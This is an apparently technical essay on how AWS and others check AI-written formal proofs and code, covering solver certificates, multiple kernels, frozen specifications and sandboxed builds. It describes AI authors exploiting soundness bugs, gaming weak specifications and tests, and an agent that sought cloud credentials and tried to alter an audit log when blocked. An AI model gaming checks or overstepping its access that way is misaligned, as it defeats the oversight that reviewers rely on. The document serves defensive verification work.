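Dafny and Verus have no direct counterpart to Comparator, because they normally produce no proof to replay. The closest substitute is a solver certificate, a record of why the solver returned "unsatisfiable".

Suppose the verifier has to show that a sorted list stays in order after the routine puts *h* in front of *a*, where the next number is *b*. It asks the solver whether three statements can all be true:

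```
h ≤ a        the routine put h before a
a ≤ b        the old list was in order
b < h        the new list is out of order
```

The solver returns "unsatisfiable", with a certificate that amounts to an instruction to add the inequalities. Both sides then total *h* + *a* + *b*, so a number would have to be less than itself. Finding the right combination may take a long search, but a checker only has to do the addition. Real certificates contain many kinds of step and can be very long, but the principle is the same. The checker can be much smaller than the solver, and the recipient can run it on a different machine.

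For a solver to produce certificates, its developers have to make it record every shortcut it takes, and it may support certificates for only some kinds of formula. Recording the steps also slows the solver down and takes storage. Philipp's 3,726 checked queries show that this can work for real Verus code, but he needed the solver extended first.

Another drawback shows up in `bv_decide`, Lean's tactic for fixed-width numbers. The tactic gets a certificate from an outside solver and checks it with a program that Lean's developers have proved correct, but it runs that program by native evaluation. As a result, Nanoda can't confirm the result, and Axiom Math's service rejects such proofs by default.

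A certificate also can't reveal that the translator gave the solver the wrong formula. The 2021 work on Boogie, Dafny's intermediate language, addresses this by having the translator produce a proof for each run, which Isabelle then checks. Nezamabadi and colleagues instead proved a translator and a compiler correct for every program in a subset of Dafny. The subset includes loops, arrays and recursive methods, which is enough to write a sorting routine, but a company with a large Dafny program would probably have to rewrite parts of it.

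Sending each formula to two unrelated solvers and requiring both to return "unsatisfiable" takes less work. The calculation for kernels applies here too, as does the caveat about flaws that an author can combine. Solvers also differ in what they can prove, so the second will often fail to verify a correct program, and someone will have to add hints until both succeed.

Installing several solvers doesn't provide this protection by itself. SPARK's verifier, GNATprove, can try several provers in turn and counts a check as proved as soon as one succeeds. This is convenient for an honest engineer, but it also lets an author get a false proof accepted by exploiting a flaw in any one prover. At the invented rates used above, with fixes taking five weeks, at least one of three provers would have an open flaw 44% of the time. If all three had to agree, the author would need an open flaw in each, which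 would happen 0.5% of the time.

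## Which AWS practices carry over and which must change

AWS now has AI systems writing some of its code and proofs, and according to Byron Cook, it checks their work largely with the tools it built for colleagues. In *A chat with Byron Cook on automated reasoning and trust in AI*, he told Werner that after ten years of proving critical components correct, the company can "simply apply the previously deployed automated reasoning tools" to the changes agents make. That is a good start, but several of those tools were enough mainly because colleagues were using them.

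### AI-written proofs at AWS

In December 2025, on The Cognitive Revolution's *The Great Security Update*, Cook described teams that pair a programmer with a language model. He said the model writes code, the existing proofs catch its mistakes, and the teams seldom have to withdraw a release. In April 2026, he told Software Engineering Daily that AWS used to have about five people who could drive the hardest proof tools, and that those people now run thousands of proof searches at once. He put the productivity gain at a thousandfold but gave no measurements.

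Running thousands of searches and keeping whatever the checker accepts is a form of selection, even if nobody adjusts the model. Vamshi and Yang saw false passes rise with the number of attempts under this kind of selection. The models may also have learned behaviors from their own training. Cook says that most model providers now train on proofs, and he cited DeepSeek as an example of Lean and reinforcement learning working together. He didn't mention that one of DeepSeek's models had exploited a bug in Lean. An AWS team that uses another company's model probably can't find out exactly what that model's training rewarded.

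AWS has published a few examples. Computer Weekly's *AWS bets big on Lean programming language to bring mathematical guarantees* reports that one scientist used a language model and Lean to prove a repair protocol correct for Aurora, an AWS database. Cook and a colleague call this protocol the company's most durability-critical distributed protocol. When asked how much time this saved, Leonardo de Moura gave no figure for Aurora, but said that verifying such a protocol could once take ten times as much effort as writing it.

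In the slide deck *Lean*, de Moura describes Waimea, a compiler of about 200,000 lines of Lean for Amazon's Trainium chips. The description of the chips' instructions changes several times a week, and the team uses Claude to keep up. Claude Code also translated a library for floating-point arithmetic from Rocq to Lean on its own. Hanno Becker and Dominic Mulligan, who co-wrote the Nitro proof, have released tools that let agents write Isabelle proofs, with or without a person's help. Amazon has also made a long-term donation to the nonprofit that develops Lean, the largest in the nonprofit's history.

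How AWS decides to accept an AI-written proof is much less clear. De Moura told Computer Weekly that the engineer specifies what must hold, the AI constructs the argument and Lean certifies each step. Pant adds that engineers should validate the meaning of a specification before anything generates code or a proof from it. Neither explains who may change the specification afterwards, which axioms are acceptable or whether a second kernel must agree. A limited search found no AWS document that does. De Moura's slides call a sandboxed Comparator with several kernels the "gold standard", so people at AWS know about this stricter check. He doesn't say whether the company requires it for its own AI-written proofs.

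### The same practices with a different author

| AWS practice | Why it was enough with colleagues | Is it enough with an AI author? | What to add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rerunning proofs on every change | The old proof failed when someone broke the code by mistake | No, because the agent can rewrite the proof too | A locked specification, a list of permitted axioms and a sandboxed build |
| Differential testing | Honest bugs had no tendency to fall where the tests were thin | Only for common inputs | Tests the author can't read or change, including extreme values and recorded traffic |
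| Reviewing specifications | Colleagues knew the purpose and would ask about a gap | No, because an omitted requirement makes the job easier | Wrong programs to reject, and another review after the proof passes |
| Relying on solvers | Nobody gained from a wrong "unsatisfiable" | No | Certificates, or agreement between two solvers |
| Writing models of hardware and libraries by hand | The people writing them wanted them to match the real thing | Yes, if the agent can't edit them | An owner for each model, and tests on the real hardware or library |
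| Leaving proof scripts unread | The kernel checked the steps, and a false theorem helped nobody | Mostly, for proofs that a kernel checks | An axiom report, two up-to-date kernels and a reader for samples and oddities |

Rerunning a proof after a code change was so useful at AWS because the proof was written before the change. An agent that changes the code and repairs the proof submits code and a proof that already match. The rerun still establishes that the new code meets the specification, provided the specification hasn't changed. The agent should therefore be allowed to change proof steps and supporting lemmas, but not the required theorem, its definitions or the permitted axioms.

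The build also needs protection. Neha Rungta, AWS's director of applied science, described an experiment in which an agent needed a package to complete a build, but its restrictions kept it from getting the package. According to MarketBeat's *Amazon.com Unveils AI Coding Tools at AWS re:Invent, Including Bug-Finding Project C2* (2026), an automatically generated news report, the agent looked for cloud credentials and tried to alter an audit log, but the restrictions blocked both attempts. Nothing in the report indicates that anyone had asked the agent to attack anything, and a proof build gives an agent similar opportunities. AWS already tells customers to put fixed controls outside an agent instead of relying on instructions to the model, and sandboxing the proof build applies that advice to AWS's own work.

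Differential testing needs more change than one might expect from the number of tests it runs. If a fault appears only for one particular 64-bit value, and the tests use random values, 100 million tests a night would take about 500 million years on average to hit it. Recording real traffic doesn't help if nobody has sent that value yet. A person who tests the smallest and largest possible values may find the fault in minutes.

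Some of those tests have to stay hidden from the model, which goes against another AWS practice. Cook says that models write better code and proofs when a team keeps its documentation, threat models and operating plans together where the model can read them. That seems sensible for everything the model needs to know, but the acceptance tests, the program that generates them and the record of which faults they missed belong where it can't read them.

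Cook has long regarded the specification as the hardest part. On The Cognitive Revolution, he showed that the requirement "all data at rest is encrypted" is ambiguous until someone decides which methods count as encryption, and whether data is at rest if it circulates through a network without ever reaching a disk. Colleagues argue about such questions until they agree, but an agent that has to produce an accepted proof may choose the reading that is easiest to prove.

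Two AWS products announced in late 2026 have AI systems write the formal rules as well. One of them, Greenlight, drafts rules from a company's documents and checks agents' actions against them. According to ITWeb's *AWS creates gateway to ‘trust’ AI agents*, it also infers rules from what agents have done before. That may save a lot of work, but an agent's past mistakes could become part of the standard for judging it. Greenlight doesn't govern proofs about code, but the equivalent mistake there would be to derive the specification from the program under review.

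The other product, Project C2, looks for bugs. An agent writes a formal description of what a program should do, checks the program against it, and writes a test to demonstrate each suspected bug. *Project C2* (Brooker, 2026) reports more than 800 bugs in 22 open-source projects, many in code that handles errors and failures. If the description is wrong, the test usually won't show a fault, and the team loses only some time. But when C2 finds nothing, there is no test to reveal that the description was too weak. C2 is therefore useful for finding reasons to reject a program, but a clean result is a poor reason to accept one.

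Solvers often fail in ways that waste engineers' time, which makes them look stricter than they are. Cook says that renaming a variable can turn a three-second check into one that takes 400 seconds or never finishes. This is a nuisance to an honest engineer, but an agent that tries thousands of small variations also sends the solver down thousands of different paths, much as a fuzzer does when it looks for bugs. Most of these attempts will fail, but the agent needs only one false "unsatisfiable" to pass the check. Amazon says it has used cvc, the line of solvers that led to cvc5, since at least 2018, so a lot of AWS's older work depends on "unsatisfiable" answers from solvers.

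The handwritten models carry over better. For the Nitro Isolation Engine, Mulligan and his colleagues defined a restricted form of Rust, called μRust, and described its behavior in Isabelle. An agent can prove things about μRust programs without being able to alter that description. For calls to an operating system or an outside library, Cook's teams often start by assuming that the call could return anything. A proof that succeeds under this assumption doesn't depend on what the call returns. If the proof fails, engineers narrow the assumption, for example by assuming the call never returns a negative number. An agent should be able to propose such a change but not make it, because a narrower assumption can also hide a bug.

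Waimea is harder to judge. Its description of the chip changes so often that de Moura calls AI essential for keeping up. If Claude edits the description, it changes part of the trusted base, so each edit needs a comparison with the real chip or an approved simulator. De Moura's slides don't say who approves the edits.

None of these AWS accounts records whether people read the company's proof scripts. De Moura gives an example in which nobody needed to supervise the author. Paulson disagrees, although he too worked on the Nitro proof. In *AI and Isabelle*, he argues that people must inspect machine-made proofs and make them readable. He once thought it close to paranoid to plan for a dishonest author, but now asks, "What if the LLM exploits some soundness bug?" After an agent translated a theorem about fair games from Lean to Isabelle in a few hours, he admitted he had no idea whether the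 result was correct.

Paulson is right that reading can help, since Wang Jingting found DeepSeek's false proofs by looking at them. But a reader can easily miss a small exploit in thousands of tedious lines, and machine-made proofs tend to be long. When Paulson had Claude translate a 214-line geometry proof from HOL Light, it grew to nearly 1,500 lines, which he cut to 900. When a kernel checks the code's proof, it makes more sense to read all the definitions, a sample of the proof, and anything surprising, such as a hard theorem with a very short proof.

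### A faster message parser

In an invented example, a company receives messages that each start with a 64-bit ID number, followed by a length and the contents. Its current parser, which people wrote in 120 lines of Lean, is clear and reliable but too slow, so the company asks an AI agent for a faster one.

The old parser can serve as the specification. In his slides, de Moura wrote a six-line program that transforms a tree and asked an AI system for a more efficient version with a proof that it always gives the same result. The system returned 70 lines of code and proof. The company does the same thing here:

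```
for every input b:     new_parse(b) = old_parse(b)
```

The agent submits 400 lines of code and 6,000 lines of proof. Proofs of that size are no longer remarkable. *Proofs Promptly* (Ioannidis, Swamy and colleagues) describes agents producing thousands of lines of machine-checked code. *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)* (Paraskevopoulou) describes a substantial compiler proof in which Claude Code wrote all the proof code with a person guiding it.

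The company runs its checks in this order:

| Check | Finding | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Review the statement before the agent starts | An early draft covers only messages of up to 1,024 bytes, but 3% of recorded messages are longer | Remove the limit, confirm that some wrong parsers fail, and freeze the challenge file |
| 2. Build the submission in a sandbox | The build tries to download a formatting tool, and the sandbox blocks it | Return it; the agent resubmits without the tool |
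| 3. Compare it with the challenge file | The theorem and the old parser are unchanged | Continue |
| 4. Read the axiom report | It lists the three standard axioms and one from native evaluation, which the agent used to check a table | Return it; the agent supplies a proof the kernel can check, and passes steps 2 to 4 |
| 5. Recheck with current versions of Lean's kernel and Nanoda | Both accept the proof | Continue |
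| 6. Inspect the code that will run | The compiler replaces one of the proved functions with a faster one that has no proof | Hold it and test the compiled program |
| 7. Compare the compiled program with the old parser | They agree on 100 million random messages and two million recorded ones, but differ when the identifying number is the largest possible | Reject |

The proof was correct, but part of it concerned a function that never ran because a faster one replaced it. The replacement used the largest 64-bit number to mark an empty slot, so it discarded any real message with that number. A human programmer could easily make the same mistake. The files don't show whether the agent had learned to avoid a difficult proof this way or had just copied a common trick for speeding up code. The company doesn't need to know which, because either way anyone who can send it a message can choose that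 number and make the message disappear.

If the company had asked only for an accepted proof and a night of random tests without a failure, it would have put this parser into service. Neither the axiom report nor a third kernel could reveal the replacement.

Fixing the one failing case wouldn't reverse the decision, because the rest of the replacement would still be unproven. The agent has to prove that the fast function always gives the same answer as the function it replaces, or remove it. The new submission then goes through steps 2 to 7 again. Step 7 needs new extreme cases, since the agent has seen the one it failed. If the agent can't produce the missing proof, the company keeps the slow parser.

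### If the author's motives do not matter

De Moura's slides list "Kernel trust: RL can't hack it" (RL is reinforcement learning) among the reasons to use Lean. The idea is that a valid proof is valid regardless of who wrote it or why. On this view, if the recipient has fixed the statement and the kernel accepts only valid proofs, a saboteur's proof is as good as a colleague's, and AWS could keep its practices without worrying about who the author is.

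The reasoning is correct, but it depends on the statement being right and the kernel having no flaw within the author's reach. When there might be such a flaw, the risk has two parts:

```
chance of a false pass   =   chance that a usable flaw is open
                             ×  chance that the author hits it
```

Suppose, as a made-up example, that a usable flaw is open 3% of the time. An honest author who would hit it once in a million submissions gets a false pass about three times in 100 million. If training has led a model to try the flaw in half its submissions, it gets a false pass 1.5% of the time. The example shows where the disagreement lies. Motives stop mattering only if the chance of an open flaw is zero, or so small that even an author who always hits the flaw poses little risk.

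De Moura gave his talk in April 2026, three months before the two July bugs in Lean's kernel came to light. Nobody has shown that reinforcement learning found either bug, so they don't refute his claim, but they do show that the first factor wasn't zero when he made it. His slide also mentions multiple independent kernels, which make that factor smaller, and the repairs since July should have reduced it further.

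Cook gives another reason to rely on proofs instead of motives. He told Software Engineering Daily that organizations control people partly through the threat of punishment, but agents "don't fear jail", so companies should write down exactly what they require and check it formally. That seems right, and it also means that the old checks relied partly on accountability. A colleague who exploited a gap in a specification would have had to explain herself when someone noticed. Agents lack that deterrent, so the specification itself has to close the gap.

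How much AWS needs to care about an author's motives depends on the tool. Motives matter least for the arithmetic library s2n-bignum, because HOL Light has a small kernel and the proofs concern assembly code, which leaves no compiler for an author to exploit between the proof and the program. Someone still has to get the specification and the processor model right. Cedar's Lean theorems are nearly as well protected if the team uses a challenge file and more than one current kernel. But those theorems are about a model of Cedar, not its production Rust code. If an agent rewrites the Rust code, only tests and human review check the result.

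SampCert, which AWS uses to add calibrated random noise to private data, also has Lean proofs. AWS wrote a program to turn the proved definitions into the code it deploys, so that program must be correct too. For the Nitro Isolation Engine, the argument covers the steps that Isabelle's kernel checks, but not μRust's match with real Rust, the Rust compiler or the locks that AWS verified with Verus.

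It fails for the authorization engine in Dafny and for the boot code's model checker, because the author's code affects the input to their solvers. Cedar's policy analysis is somewhat better because the team has proved most of the translation correct, but it still relies on the last step of that translation and the solver being correct.

AWS is also building Strata, a framework in Lean for describing programming languages. Cook told Computer Weekly that Strata lets the company verify code that agents generate and execute on their own. According to de Moura's slides, Strata currently relies on a solver for the final step in checking Python, Java and JavaScript, and the long-term aim is to reason about those programs directly in Lean. So for now, the author's motives still matter when AWS uses Strata to verify AI-written code.

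### What the added checks cost

Computer time is a small part of the resources needed when a kernel checks the proof. Going by the figures for Lean's mathematical library, requiring Nanoda as well as Lean's own kernel adds roughly 50% to the checking time, which is very little for a 6,000-line proof. If the parsers run about as fast as Cedar, another 100 million comparisons fit easily into the same night.

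The added effort is harder to estimate for solver-based tools, because none of the AWS accounts gives a figure for the extra hints a second solver would need or for the time it takes to produce and store certificates.

The main expense is staff time. At an assumed 100 lines an hour, reading the parser's 400 lines of code takes half a day, and its 6,000 lines of proof a week and a half. Reading every proof in full would therefore be by far the most expensive addition, and probably the least useful for proofs that pass two current kernels.

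The rest should still preserve most of the time AI saves. De Moura's slides describe a project outside AWS in which Ilya Sergey used Claude to write 39,000 lines of Lean about a programming language. It took 27 working days, compared with an estimated five or six months without AI. If careful acceptance had added ten days, the work would still have taken about a third of the estimated time.

Cook's thousandfold gain is more vulnerable. He estimates that only about 3,000 people in the world specialize in this field. An expert who spends half a day on each submission can accept ten a week, even if the agents produce thousands. Reviewing a specification once and using it many times gets around this limit. The company in the example could ask for a faster parser every month against the same frozen statement, and its experts would have to read only the new code and anything the checks flagged.
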